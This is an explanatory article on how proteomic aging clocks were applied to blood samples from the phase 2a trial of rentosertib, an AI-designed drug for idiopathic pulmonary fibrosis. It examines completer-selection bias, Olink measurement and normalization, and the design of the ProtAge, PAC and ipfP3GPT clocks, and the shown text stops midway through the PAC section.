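# Aging clocks used to measure rentosertib's effect on biological age

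## The drug, the trial and what an aging clock estimates

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. On September 7, 2026, the drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, and academic co-authors, some of them at Harvard Medical School, reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that six aging clocks gave lower predicted ages for patients taking the drug than for patients on placebo. An aging clock is a statistical model that estimates age or risk of death from molecular measurements, here protein levels in blood. The study reused samples from 42 of the 71 patients in an earlier trial, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. In The Star's *Early data indicates an AI-generated drug could slow ageing*, a reprint from The New York Times, Vadim Gladyshev of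 Harvard, who helped build one of the clocks, called it the first study to show clearly that predicted biological age can fall, but he also thought it far from conclusive. During peer review, the authors removed statements that the drug had established anti-aging activity in people. The company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov (2026), told the referees that they had recast the study as a blueprint for using clocks in disease trials, according to the peer review file of *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*.

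### IPF and the protein TNIK

Age is a very strong risk factor for IPF, which mostly affects people over 60. Doctors diagnose it more than 60 times as often in people aged 75 and over as in people aged 18 to 34, according to *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account of the trial. In the lungs, fibroblasts, the cells that make the fibrous material between other cells, multiply and turn into myofibroblasts, which make far too much of this material. The tissue stiffens and less oxygen gets into the blood. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) puts median survival without treatment at two to three years. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose physician Xu Zuojun led the rentosertib trial, gives a mean of three to four years after diagnosis.

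Regulators have approved three drugs for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), nintedanib, pirfenidone and more recently nerandomilast, and *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes all three as slowing the disease. Doctors track the disease mainly by forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. FVC usually falls in IPF, and the older treatments do not reliably raise it.

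Rentosertib blocks TNIK (TRAF2- and NCK-interacting kinase), an enzyme that changes what other proteins do by attaching phosphate groups to them. TNIK acts in several of the signaling pathways that control whether cells divide, specialize or build tissue. In one of these, the Wnt pathway, it binds directly to two of the proteins that switch on the pathway's genes, as *Most Promising Emerging Therapies for Pulmonary Fibrosis* explains. It also takes part in signaling by TGF-β, the growth factor that pushes fibroblasts to become myofibroblasts. Cancer researchers had pursued TNIK for years because of its role in Wnt signaling, but nobody had studied it as a treatment target in IPF.

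That gap in the literature was one reason Insilico's software picked TNIK. The company's target-finding platform, PandaOmics, started from gene-activity data on tissue from people with IPF. It scored genes by several methods: whether their activity differed in diseased tissue, where they sat in networks of interacting proteins, whether they could plausibly cause the changes seen, and what information papers, grants and trials contained about them. Ren and colleagues then restricted the list to novel kinases and receptor kinases that a small molecule could plausibly block, and TNIK ranked first among the top five candidates. They had tested the general approach by training models on data from before a certain date and checking whether the models predicted the targets that drug companies later took up. The ranking is a real result, but it depended on criteria that people chose, and the list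 would have been different if they had not asked for a novel kinase.

A second program, Chemistry42, proposed molecules to fit the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the source of its phosphate groups. The first batch that chemists made and tested blocked TNIK well, but liver preparations broke the molecules down too fast and they dissolved poorly, so the team modified them until it had a usable compound. That compound, now called rentosertib, appears in older documents as INS018_055 or ISM001-055. In enzyme tests it halved TNIK's activity at a concentration of 31 nanomolar, lower than for any other kinase examined in detail. At higher but still sub-micromolar concentrations it also blocked other kinases involved in fibrosis, including a TGF-β receptor, so an effect in patients might not come from blocking TNIK alone. The clock study could not determine whether it did, because its blood panel does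 not measure TNIK, as Zhavoronkov acknowledged to the referees.

The evidence for TNIK as an *aging* target is separate and thinner. *Hallmarks of aging-based dual-purpose disease and age-associated targets predicted using PandaOmics* (Pun, Leung and colleagues, 2022) applied the same platform to 14 diseases for which age is a strong risk factor and 19 for which it is not. Pun and colleagues searched the literature for links between 300 high-ranking genes and the "hallmarks of aging", a widely used list of processes that go wrong as organisms get older, which they extended with a few candidate hallmarks. They found at least one link for 145 genes, including TNIK, which was one of 30 genes connected with stiffening of the material between cells. TNIK was not among the nine targets they finally recommended. *AI Meets IPF* makes a bolder case, describing TNIK as a central hub gene in biological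 aging and a consistently strong predictor in published clocks that use gene activity or DNA methylation, the chemical tags on DNA.

*AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined rentosertib's effect on senescence, a state in which damaged cells stop dividing and release inflammatory proteins. The team induced senescence in human lung and skin fibroblasts with a two-hour dose of the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin, and also in lung fibroblasts by letting them divide until they no longer could. Rentosertib and silencing the TNIK gene each reduced the signs of senescence and the release of inflammatory proteins. The gene-silencing result is more useful because it does not depend on what else the drug blocks. The team did these experiments on cultured cells in Insilico's own laboratory and published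 them after the patient trial had finished. The results made TNIK inhibition a reasonable candidate for a geroprotector, a treatment that slows aging itself and not only one disease, but could not show that it was one.

### The phase 2a trial

A phase 2a trial is a small, early test in patients, mainly of safety and dose. This one is named GENESIS-IPF and registered as NCT05938920. The registry entry, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)* (2023), lists its primary objective as safety and tolerability over up to 12 weeks. Lung function was secondary, and the stated objective did not include aging.

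The investigators enrolled 71 adults at 21 sites in China, by the count of Lobo, in *IPF treatment ISM001-055 safe, improves lung function, data show*; *AI Meets IPF* gives 22. Enrollment began in June 2023 and the last patient finished in August 2024. Chance decided who went into which of four arms, and neither patients nor doctors knew the assignment:

| Arm | Patients | Total daily dose |
|---|---|---|
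| Placebo | 17 | none |
| 30 mg once daily | 18 | 30 mg |
| 30 mg twice daily | 18 | 60 mg |
| 60 mg once daily | 18 | 60 mg |

Two of the arms took the same daily amount of the drug, one as a single 60 mg dose and the other as two 30 mg doses. Zhavoronkov told the referees that the single 60 mg dose produces peak blood concentrations two to three times those from 30 mg taken once or twice a day. Patients could stay on their existing medication, and about half the cohort was taking nintedanib or pirfenidone.

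After 12 weeks, FVC had risen by an average of 98.4 mL in the arm taking 60 mg once daily and fallen by 20.3 mL on placebo. *AI Meets IPF* gives 95% confidence intervals for these changes of 10.9 to 185.9 mL on the drug and -116.1 to 75.6 mL on placebo. If the two groups are treated as independent, the difference between them is about 119 mL, with a margin of error of roughly 125 to 130 mL. The result is therefore encouraging but does not quite exclude a difference of zero.

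FVC is also a noisy measurement, because it depends on how hard a person blows. Two patients, one assigned to placebo and one to 30 mg once daily, each had readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. In an arm of 17 or 18 people, an error of that size in one person moves the average by about 35 mL. Insilico also published the results without those two patients. The phase 3 trial that began in 2026 will be a better test of the drug's effect on lung function.

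Adverse events occurred at similar rates in every arm, few were serious, and they went away when patients stopped the drug. The main problem was liver toxicity. The Next Web reported that seven patients discontinued because of it and that four of them were also taking nintedanib. Nintedanib can injure the liver by itself. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* also lists diarrhea and low blood potassium. The discontinuations matter for the clock study because it used only patients who had finished the trial.

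Before anyone applied an aging clock to the patients' blood, the investigators had measured proteins in their serum as an exploratory part of the trial. Levels of COL1A1, a component of the collagen that builds up in scar tissue, fell in all three treated arms, most in the arm taking 60 mg once daily. Patients whose COL1A1 fell more tended to gain more FVC. IL-10, a protein that damps inflammation, rose over time in patients taking 60 mg.

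### From blood proteins to a number of years

*The AccelerAge framework* recounts that Alex Comfort, a founder of aging research, wrote of an "age clock" in 1969. The first modern aging clocks used DNA methylation, and protein-based clocks came later. *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies* (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes proteins as especially promising because they do so much of the body's work and many drugs act on them.

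Whatever the molecule, the basic recipe is much the same. Researchers measure it, or more often thousands of different ones, in a large group of people whose ages they know. They then fit a formula that gets from the measurements to the age. In the simplest case the formula is a weighted sum:

predicted age = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is the level of one protein in a person's blood, each b is the weight given to that protein, and b₀ is a constant. Fitting means choosing the weights that bring the predicted ages as close as possible to the true ages across the whole group, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. With thousands of proteins and a limited number of people, a formula can fit the training group very closely by matching chance patterns in its data. Researchers guard against this with a penalty that pushes most weights toward zero, and they test the formula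 on people whose data were not used to fit it.

After that the weights stay fixed. To get a new person's predicted age, researchers measure the same proteins and put the levels into the formula. The age gap is the predicted age minus the person's calendar age, so a 65-year-old with a predicted age of 70 has an age gap of +5 years. A patient's calendar age rises by less than a quarter of a year during a 12-week trial, so any change in the age gap comes almost entirely from a change in the predicted age.

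If a clock trained on calendar age worked perfectly, it would return everyone's calendar age and every age gap would be zero. The gap is the clock's error, and it is useful only if some of that error carries information about how fast a person is aging. This is an assumption, and Sluiskes, Goeman and colleagues (2024) treat it as one in *Clarifying the biological and statistical assumptions of cross-sectional biological age predictors*. Some of the gap surely comes from other sources, such as a recent infection, a medicine or the handling of the sample. *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* cites one study in which repeat runs of a well-known methylation clock differed by a median of 3.6 years. Averaging over a group of patients shrinks random error like this, but it does not remove an error that all the patients share.

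*Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors, incident chronic diseases* followed Europeans for up to 28 years and found that, for every clock tested, people with larger protein-based age gaps had a higher risk of death. This is good evidence that the gap reflects something about health, but it is harder to establish that the gap measures aging.

### Biological age

Aging clocks are supposed to estimate biological age, but researchers do not agree on what that is. *LinAge2* defines a person's biological age as the age at which members of a reference group have the same risk of death and age-related disease as that person. By this definition, a 65-year-old whose risks match those of a typical 72-year-old has a biological age of 72. *Do we actually need aging clocks?* gives a list of tests instead. Biological age should predict both remaining lifespan and the onset of chronic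 diseases of age better than calendar age does, and it should distinguish people with such diseases from healthy people born in the same year.

Neither approach supplies a direct measurement. A new blood-pressure cuff can be checked against a sensor inside an artery, and if the two disagree, the cuff is wrong. Biological age has no such reference measurement. Calendar age is easy to verify, but biological age is meant to improve on it. Death is observable, but it happens once, usually long after the blood test, and for many reasons besides aging. Risk of death can be observed only as a death rate among similar people, so no one can measure it in an individual to check the clock's estimate.

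*Do we actually need aging clocks?* concludes that every new clock defines its own biological age through its training data and type of model. In practice, "biological age" in a trial report means predicted age, the number that a particular clock returned for a particular sample. Two clocks that give a patient different ages may both be working as intended.

### Chronological and mortality clocks

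Clocks disagree in this way mainly because they are trained to predict different things. A chronological clock is trained on people's calendar ages. A mortality clock is trained on follow-up records of who died and when, and it estimates a person's risk of death. Its makers usually convert that risk into years by finding the age at which it is typical.

A chronological clock and a mortality clock can give the same person very different ages, as an invented example with two proteins shows. Protein A rises steadily with age in almost everyone but has little to do with who dies. Protein B barely changes with age but is high in people who are seriously ill. Suppose one extra unit of B doubles the risk of death, and that in the general population this risk doubles with every eight years of age. A mortality clock will then count that unit as eight years, while a chronological clock will rely on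 A and almost ignore B.

| Protein | Years per unit, chronological clock | Years per unit, mortality clock | Patient's level before treatment | Patient's level after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 8 | +2 | +1 |

Levels are in units above the population average, and both clocks start from 60, the average age of the training group. Before treatment, the chronological clock gives this patient 60 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 71 years. The mortality clock gives 60 + 1 + 2 + 16 = 79. If the patient is 65, the age gaps are +6 and +14.

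If a drug lowers protein C by one unit and changes nothing else, the chronological clock's estimate falls by one year, to 70, and the mortality clock's estimate falls by eight years, to 71. If it lowered protein A by one unit instead, the chronological clock's estimate would fall by six years and the mortality clock's by one.

Real clocks use anywhere from a handful of inputs to thousands, and some are not weighted sums. Some mortality clocks also take calendar age as an input, and no drug can change that part of the reading. GrimAge, a widely used methylation clock, is one example, according to *Metabolomic age (MileAge) predicts health and life span*.

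Mortality clocks have a better record than chronological clocks for judging health. According to *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise*, the early methylation clocks trained on calendar age predict it very accurately but have only weak and inconsistent associations with illness and death, while clocks trained on mortality do much better. *LinAge2* reports the same result from a comparison of clinical and methylation clocks. A chronological clock gets its accuracy from proteins like A, which track calendar age closely in both sick and healthy people, and the fitting does not favor proteins like C.

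The strength of a mortality clock, though, makes it harder to interpret in people with a fatal disease. It should read high in IPF, as Zhavoronkov argued to the referees, because patients' risk of death is high. But if protein C comes from scarred lung tissue, a drug that heals some of the scarring will take eight years off the patient's predicted age without slowing aging anywhere else in the body.

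## Choosing the patients and measuring their blood proteins

The rentosertib trial selected its 71 patients before anyone thought of applying aging clocks to them. According to the registry entry, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*, patients had to be at least 40 years old and in stable condition, with a forced vital capacity (FVC) of at least 40% of their predicted normal value. Their lungs' capacity to pass gas into the blood had to be between 25% and 80% of normal. The trial excluded anyone whose disease had suddenly worsened in the previous four months or who would not stop smoking. Patients taking nintedanib or pirfenidone could join only if their treatment had been steady for more than eight weeks. Rules like these exclude many people whose blood proteins would be changing quickly for reasons unrelated to the drug.

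The clock study used 42 of the trial's 71 patients. These patients had finished the trial, had an exact age on record and had agreed in writing to molecular research on their samples. All three conditions reduced the number, although The Next Web mentions only consent. An exact age is needed to compute an age gap, and the requirement to have finished the trial proved contentious. The mean age was 67.1. Three of the four groups had 11 patients and the other had 9. Each group had started with 17 or 18, so the smallest had lost about half its patients and the others more than a third.

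### Two accounts of the selection

The team first described the selection differently. They had submitted the paper to *Nature*, where a referee noted that some patients had left the trial because of adverse events and asked how the team had chosen whose serum to analyze. In his reply, printed in *Nature Biotechnology*'s Peer Review File, Zhavoronkov listed three criteria: consent, completion of the trial "without severe adverse events requiring discontinuation", and complete protein data at every time point. He added that the trial protocol had set these criteria in advance.

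When the paper moved to *Nature Biotechnology*, one of the referees there took up the question and was not satisfied with that answer. The referee wrote that if the team had systematically left out patients who reacted badly to the drug, the results could be biased toward showing a benefit, and that severe reactions might themselves be biological responses the study should count.

Zhavoronkov then withdrew the description as imprecise and said the criteria were completion, exact age and consent. Six of the 42 patients did have adverse events of grade 3 (severe) or higher on the usual five-grade scale, two of them on placebo. The main analysis included all six, and a repeat analysis without them gave similar results.

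The corrected account is more similar to the first than it seems. In both, patients had to finish the trial to be included, so anyone who quit in week 5 because of liver toxicity is missing.

### How an analysis of completers can mislead

Randomization makes the arms of a trial comparable at assignment, apart from chance differences. If patients then leave for different reasons in different arms, those who remain may no longer be comparable.

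Suppose a drug has no effect on predicted age. Each arm starts with 18 patients. Twelve are robust, and their predicted age stays the same over 12 weeks. The other six are frail, and theirs rises by three years. The drug harms the liver, and all six frail patients who take it quit. Six patients also leave the placebo arm, but for reasons unrelated to their health, such as moving to another city, so they are representative of the arm, with four robust and two frail.

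| Group | Robust patients (change 0) | Frail patients (change +3 years) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, everyone | 12 | 6 | +1 year |
| Drug, everyone | 12 | 6 | +1 year |
| Placebo, completers only | 8 | 4 | +1 year |
| Drug, completers only | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The arms do not differ when everyone who started is counted, but among the completers, a drug with no effect appears to lower predicted age by a year. The group sizes don't reveal this bias, because both arms end with 12 patients. Comparing each patient with their own baseline doesn't remove it either, since every number in the table is already a change from baseline. Zhavoronkov relied on such within-person comparisons when a referee asked for better baseline data. They remove lasting differences between patients, but not differences in how the patients would have changed without the drug.

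The bias can also make a drug look less effective than it is. If frail patients on placebo leave because they are getting worse, while the drug keeps similar patients well enough to stay, the placebo group will look too healthy.

There is reason to suspect that the arms of the actual trial lost different kinds of patients. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the main trial report, lists at least one adverse event during treatment for 70.6% of the placebo arm, 72.2% of the arm taking 30 mg once daily and 83.3% of each of the other two. Those rates are fairly close, but the events that most often made patients stop were liver toxicity and diarrhea, which a drug can easily cause. Data from 42 completers cannot show the size or even the direction of the resulting bias.

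The conditions about consent and exact age are less worrying, because the drug could not have influenced either if patients had settled both before their first dose. Such conditions make the sample less typical of people with IPF, but they create differences between the arms only by chance.

So the correction answers one part of the objection. The team did not exclude completers who had severe events. These events were also no more common among the treated patients it kept than among those on placebo. There were four among 31 or 33 treated patients and two among 9 or 11 on placebo, depending on which arm was the small one. These numbers are too small to support any finer comparison.

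The analysis still leaves out the patients who left the trial. The standard remedy is to analyze all patients in the arm they were randomly assigned to, using whatever samples they gave before leaving. Someone who quit in week 5 could already have given blood three times. Zhavoronkov told the first referees that the team could not extend the selection because it did not legally control the data or the specimens. The referee who had pressed the point at Nature Biotechnology eventually accepted the paper, saying the team had dealt with the concerns "mainly by backtracking on their claims".

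### Four blood samples per patient

The investigators took blood before treatment and at weeks 2, 4 and 12, which makes 168 samples if none is missing. One referee wanted week 8 data as well, because the effect measured by the clocks was largest at week 4 and smaller at week 12. The trial plan included a cough questionnaire at week 8 but no protein measurement, so the data can't show when the effect faded between weeks 4 and 12.

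Another referee wondered whether patients dropping out could explain the fading. That is unlikely within this group, because all 42 stayed to the end. The missing patients could have biased the comparison at every time point, but their absence did not change who was included in the average between week 4 and week 12.

Each patient had only one baseline sample, and the changes at weeks 2, 4 and 12 were all calculated from it. If a passing infection made a patient's baseline reading two years too high, all three changes would look two years too favorable. Agreement among the three time points is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

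A referee noticed that the paper's abstract said plasma while the text said serum, and the abstract was changed to serum. Plasma is the liquid part of blood that has been kept from clotting. Serum is the liquid left after blood clots. It has lost some clotting proteins and gained proteins released by platelets, so the difference matters for any clock trained on plasma. The data record, Insilico Medicine's *Proteomic for IPF patients plasma samples in INS018_055 phase 2a* (2025), also says plasma in its title but serum in its description.

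### How Olink detects a protein

The laboratory measured the samples with Olink Explore 3072, a panel from a Swedish company now owned by Thermo Fisher. The panel uses the proximity extension assay, which represents the amount of a protein by the number of copies of a piece of DNA. Sequencing machines can count millions of DNA fragments at once, which makes it practical to measure thousands of proteins together.

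The test uses two antibodies for each protein, which attach to different places on its surface. Each antibody carries a short strand of DNA, and the two strands match. When both antibodies sit on the same protein molecule, the strands are close enough to pair up. An enzyme called DNA polymerase then extends them into double-stranded DNA containing a barcode for that protein.

The laboratory copies these pieces by PCR, the standard method for multiplying DNA. *Basal cell adhesion molecule (BCAM) promotes mesothelial-to-mesenchymal transition and tumor angiogenesis*, a cancer study that used the same panel, describes a second round of PCR that adds another tag to identify the sample. A sequencing machine reads the mixture, and software counts how often each combination of protein and sample occurs.

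Requiring two antibodies makes the counts more accurate. Antibodies sometimes stick to the wrong protein, and in a test with a single antibody each mistake would add to the signal. Here, an antibody that binds the wrong protein alone has no matching strand nearby, so it produces no barcode. According to *A ligase-based toolbox for research and diagnostics in molecular medicine*, a review from the group that founded Olink, current versions measure more than 5,000 proteins in just two microliters of sample.

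The panel covers fewer different proteins than the 3072 in its name. *Preserved ratio impaired spirometry, plasma proteomics, and incident heart failure* reports 2,923 distinct proteins across the panel's eight sub-panels, and a few, such as the inflammatory protein IL-6, appear on more than one. The clock study analyzed 2,841, or 82 fewer. It most likely removed assays that failed quality checks, which is a routine step, but this is an inference.

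### From counts to NPX

Besides the amount of protein, raw counts can vary with how much sequencing each sample gets and with slight differences in how well the chemistry works from one plate (a tray of 96 small sample wells) to another. To correct for this, Olink converts the counts to NPX, its relative log2 scale, in two or three steps.

The first step uses an extension control, a known standard added to every sample. Its DNA strands are always together, so its count reflects the chemistry and sequencing and not the patient's blood:

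ExtNPX = log₂(count for the protein ÷ count for the extension control)

The second step uses plate controls, which are wells containing the same reference material on every plate:

NPX = ExtNPX − median ExtNPX of the plate controls for that protein

If a patient's baseline sample gives 8,000 counts for a protein and 1,000 for the extension control, the ratio is 8 and ExtNPX is log₂ of 8, or 3. If the plate controls have a median of 2 for this protein, its NPX is 3 − 2 = 1, which means its level is about twice that in the reference material. If the patient's week 4 sample gives 4,000 counts against 1,000 for the control, ExtNPX is 2 and NPX is 0. NPX has fallen by one unit, so the protein level has fallen by about half.

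Projects that fill more than one plate usually get a third step, intensity normalization. For each protein, the software subtracts the plate's median NPX so that every plate has the same median. Olink notes that this assumes the plates' true medians were already very similar, which holds if the laboratory assigned the samples to plates at random.

Intensity normalization can erase a real drug effect if the plates don't each contain a mix of arms and time points. For example, if a laboratory puts all the baseline samples on one plate and all the week 4 samples on another, and the drug halves a protein in every patient, the second plate's median for that protein will be one unit lower on the log2 scale. Normalization would remove this drug effect as if it were a fault of the plate. A trial with 168 samples needs at least two plates, so the layout has to mix arms and time points on each one.

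### What a relative scale allows

NPX has no fixed zero and no units such as nanograms per milliliter. Olink warns that two proteins with the same NPX may be present at quite different concentrations. But NPX can safely be used to compare one protein across samples from the same project, such as those taken from a patient at different points in the trial. A change from 0.8 to 0.3 is a fall of half a unit wherever the zero is.

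Large projects need extra steps to keep their measurements on one scale. Olink's *UKB* describes the company's work for UK Biobank, the British health study that supplied training data for several clocks. The samples arrived in seven batches, and Olink placed 87 at random on each plate, along with the controls. After evening out the plates within each batch, it used the first batch it had run as the reference and shifted each protein's values in the other batches until the medians matched. In the resulting data, batch accounted for less than 10% of the variation in every protein, and plate accounted for less than 10% in 99.5% of proteins.

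None of this puts a separate Chinese trial on the UK Biobank scale. Suppose IPF doubles the level of a protein in every patient. One project measures healthy volunteers, another measures IPF patients, and each sets its own median to zero. The typical volunteer and the typical patient then both have an NPX of 0, and the doubling doesn't show. To put two projects on the same scale, laboratories measure some of the same samples in both and use the differences to calculate how far to shift each protein's values.

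If a clock is a weighted sum of protein levels, a constant shift in a protein's measured level changes every patient's predicted age by the same amount. The shift can make the whole group look too old or too young at baseline, but it cancels when researchers subtract the baseline predicted age from a later one. It may not cancel completely in a clock with a more complicated formula.

### The data deposit

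The protein data are in a repository at the China National Center for Bioinformation under the number OMIX008341. Insilico Medicine submitted them as a single 3.9-megabyte spreadsheet in December 2024, and the repository released the record in March 2025, before the main trial report came out. Anyone can find the record, but researchers need permission to download the file. Even this limited access goes beyond the plan in the registry entry, which was not to share individual patients' data.

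The stated purpose of the protein measurements was to investigate how rentosertib works in IPF, and the registry lists no protein measure among the trial's endpoints. According to Zhavoronkov, the six clocks were either published in 2024 or 2025 or still under review, so they appeared after the trial had begun. The original trial plan is therefore very unlikely to have named them, even if it set the rules for choosing patients.

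At first the deposit limited what the team could check. Zhavoronkov told the *Nature* referees that it contained only NPX values, FVC and age, with no sex, disease severity or intermediate FVC readings. Later the team got written permission from the organization that collected the data to also report sex, body mass index and adverse-event grades. The team also released proteoclock, software that runs all six clocks through one interface. Researchers who obtain the spreadsheet can use proteoclock to recompute the predicted ages, but they cannot redo the normalization from the original counts with NPX values alone.

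## Three clocks that give one age for the whole body: ProtAge, PAC and ipfP3GPT

Three of the six clocks in proteoclock turn a blood sample into one age for the whole body, while the other three belong to two families that use organ-specific proteins. In *Proteomic aging clock predicts mortality and risk of common age-related diseases*, Argentieri, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained ProtAge to predict calendar age. In *Proteomic aging clock (PAC) predicts age‐related outcomes in middle‐aged and older adults*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained PAC to predict death. In *AI-driven toolset for IPF and aging research*, Galkin, Chen and colleagues (2025), all at Insilico, trained ipfP3GPT to predict calendar age.

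| | ProtAge | PAC | ipfP3GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Chronological | Mortality | Chronological |
| People in the training data | 31,808 | 37,115 | 55,319 |
| Inputs to the final formula | 204 proteins | 128 proteins and calendar age | 2,923 proteins |
| Algorithm | Boosted decision trees | Cox regression, then Gompertz models | Neural network |
| Correlation with calendar age in people outside the training data | 0.94 | 0.77 | About 0.92 |
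| Tests outside UK Biobank | China and Finland | None | 84 people in a COVID-19 study |
| Tests against later deaths | Yes | Yes | None |

All three teams trained their clocks on data from UK Biobank volunteers, although Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said in a comment in The Next Web that the six clocks share no training data. UK Biobank's protein data come from plasma, whereas the trial's samples were serum.

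### ProtAge

Argentieri and colleagues used 45,441 randomly chosen UK Biobank participants aged 39 to 71, with 70% for training and the other 13,633 for testing. They trained six kinds of model on 2,897 proteins: two weighted sums with penalties, three neural networks and LightGBM, which uses boosted decision trees. LightGBM came second on the British test set but did best, by a clear margin, on separate samples from China and Finland, so the team chose it.

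The team tried three deep learning models, which are neural networks with several layers, for ProtAge and rejected them. Some accounts still wrongly class ProtAge as deep learning.

A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether protein A is above a certain level, and assigns the same number to everyone in a group. Boosting adds up the numbers from many small trees. The model starts with the average age, 57, as its estimate for everyone. The first tree separates out groups for which this estimate is wrong in the same direction. If people with a lot of protein A are on average six years older than the estimate, the model raises their estimate by a fraction of those six years. The next tree does the same with the errors that remain. Argentieri and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 trees and stopped adding them once 20 in a row had brought no improvement.

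Trees can capture patterns that a weighted sum misses, such as a protein that matters only when another one is high. But they make the clock sensitive to the scale of the measurements. Suppose a tree adds two years when a protein's NPX is above 1.0, and a treatment lowers a patient's NPX from 1.2 to 0.8. The estimate drops by two years. If the patient's samples were serum and the protein reads 0.5 units higher in serum than in plasma, the readings are 1.7 and 1.3. Both are above 1.0, so the estimate doesn't change. In a weighted sum, the extra 0.5 units would cancel when the two estimates are subtracted. The problem is less severe with thousands of trees that split at different levels, but it remains.

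To handle differences in scale, ProtAge rescales each protein within each cohort so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then centers the values on the median. This works well for thousands of people but could exaggerate changes in a small trial, because the highest and lowest of 168 samples will usually be closer together than those of 45,441. If a protein's NPX spans eight units in UK Biobank and four in the trial, a fall of half a unit is 6% of the range in UK Biobank but 12.5% in the trial. Anyone applying ProtAge to trial samples therefore has to choose which range to use, and that choice affects the size of the result.

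The team used a method called Boruta to reduce the number of proteins. It makes a shuffled copy of each protein's measurements, so the copy has realistic values but no connection with age. The model then trains on the real and shuffled proteins together, and Boruta keeps only the real proteins that contribute more to the predictions than every shuffled copy. After 200 rounds, 204 proteins were left, and they predicted age about as well as all 2,897 had.

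On the British test set, predicted and calendar age had a correlation of 0.94, and the predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in age (an R² of 0.88). The correlation was 0.92 among 3,977 people in China and 0.94 among 1,990 in Finland. Argentieri and colleagues describe this as similar accuracy, but the typical error, calculated from the R² and the spread of ages in each sample, is just under three years in Britain and about five years in both China and Finland. Ages in the Chinese and Finnish samples were more spread out, which makes it easier to get a high correlation despite larger errors. Part of the increase in error probably comes from people outside the training ages, since decision trees cannot follow a trend beyond the data they were fitted to. For the same reason, ProtAge will tend to give ages that are too low for trial patients well over 71.

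The Chinese result is still the most relevant one for a trial in China, and it is a fair test because the final model was trained without Chinese data. In a 2023 preprint with the same title, Argentieri, Xiao and colleagues trained an earlier version on both British and Chinese participants. Leaving out the Chinese participants made the final version's training data less varied but allowed the team to use them as an independent check.

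A version with only 20 proteins still reached a correlation of 0.89. Seven of those 20 help cells stick together or belong to the fibrous material between cells, including elastin and a form of collagen. Argentieri and colleagues see this as a sign that changes in this material are a basic part of aging. The same material builds up in the lungs of people with IPF, so a drug for fibrosis could plausibly change some of the proteins that ProtAge relies on most.

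#### What the ProtAge gap predicts

ProtAge was trained only on calendar age, but its age gap predicts illness. During 11 to 16 years of follow-up in UK Biobank, people with larger gaps had higher rates of death and of 13 of the 14 common non-cancer diseases studied (the exception was Parkinson's disease). These results are adjusted for age, sex, smoking, exercise, deprivation, weight and high blood pressure. Each extra year of gap was associated with a 16% higher rate of Alzheimer's disease and a 10% higher rate of chronic kidney disease.

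The 5% of people with the largest gaps had proteins that made them look an average of 6.3 years older than they were. Argentieri and colleagues estimate that these people died at 1.9 times the rate of people with no gap. This implies that the death rate rises by about 11% per year of gap, since 1.11 to the power of 6.3 is about 1.9. Among 65-year-olds in the top tenth for gap size, 55% died during follow-up.

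The ProtAge gap reflects something besides diagnosed illness, at least in the general population. The team tested this in 20,315 participants who had not been diagnosed with any of 26 major diseases before or after the blood test. In this group, larger gaps were still associated with a slower walking pace, a weaker grip, worse lung function and shorter telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes that tend to shorten with age.

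People with more diagnosed illnesses have only slightly larger ProtAge gaps on average. Among people who joined the study in their forties, those with four or more lifetime diagnoses had an average gap 1.5 years larger than those with none. For people aged 51 to 65, the difference was 0.8 years. Both differences are smaller than the clock's typical error for one person, so a ProtAge gap is informative about large groups but much less informative about an individual. A shift of several years in a group's average gap would be large compared with the differences associated with illness.

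The team also checked whether the clock's proteins keep their relationship with age. Data on 149 of them came from 1,085 volunteers who had given blood three times over at least nine years. The proteins that rose most with age at one visit also did so at the others, so the pattern across the population is stable. A 12-week trial needs an untreated person's reading to stay about the same from one month to the next, which this check didn't test.

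### PAC and the conversion of death risk into years

Kuo and colleagues wanted a clock that predicts death. They used data from 53,021 UK Biobank participants, 88% of them chosen at random, and put 37,115 in the training set. In the training set, 4,034 people died during an average follow-up of 13.3 years.

Nine in ten participants were still alive when follow-up ended, so their lifespans are unknown. Ordinary regression can't handle such data well, and leaving these people out would discard the fact that they survived that long. The usual solution is a Cox model, which gives each person a risk score, again a weighted sum of protein levels. In this model, a person's death rate at any moment is a baseline rate, the same for everyone, multiplied by e^score. A person whose score is higher by 0.7 has about twice the death rate, because e^0.7 is about 2.

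For each death, the fitting calculates the probability that this person, among everyone still alive, would be the one to die. Suppose three people are alive, and the current weights give them e^score values of 4, 2 and 2. If the person with the 4 dies, these weights gave that outcome a probability of 4 ÷ 8, or one half, whereas weights that treated all three alike would have given it one third. The best weights make the product of these probabilities over all 4,034 deaths as large as possible. Survivors also affect the weights because they are included in every comparison.

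The team added a LASSO penalty, which sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. This left 128 of the 2,920 proteins, along with calendar age.

A Cox score ranks people by risk but isn't an age. It doesn't even give an absolute risk, because the model never specifies the baseline rate. To get years, Kuo and colleagues used the Gompertz curve, named after the actuary who noticed two centuries ago that adults' death rates rise exponentially:

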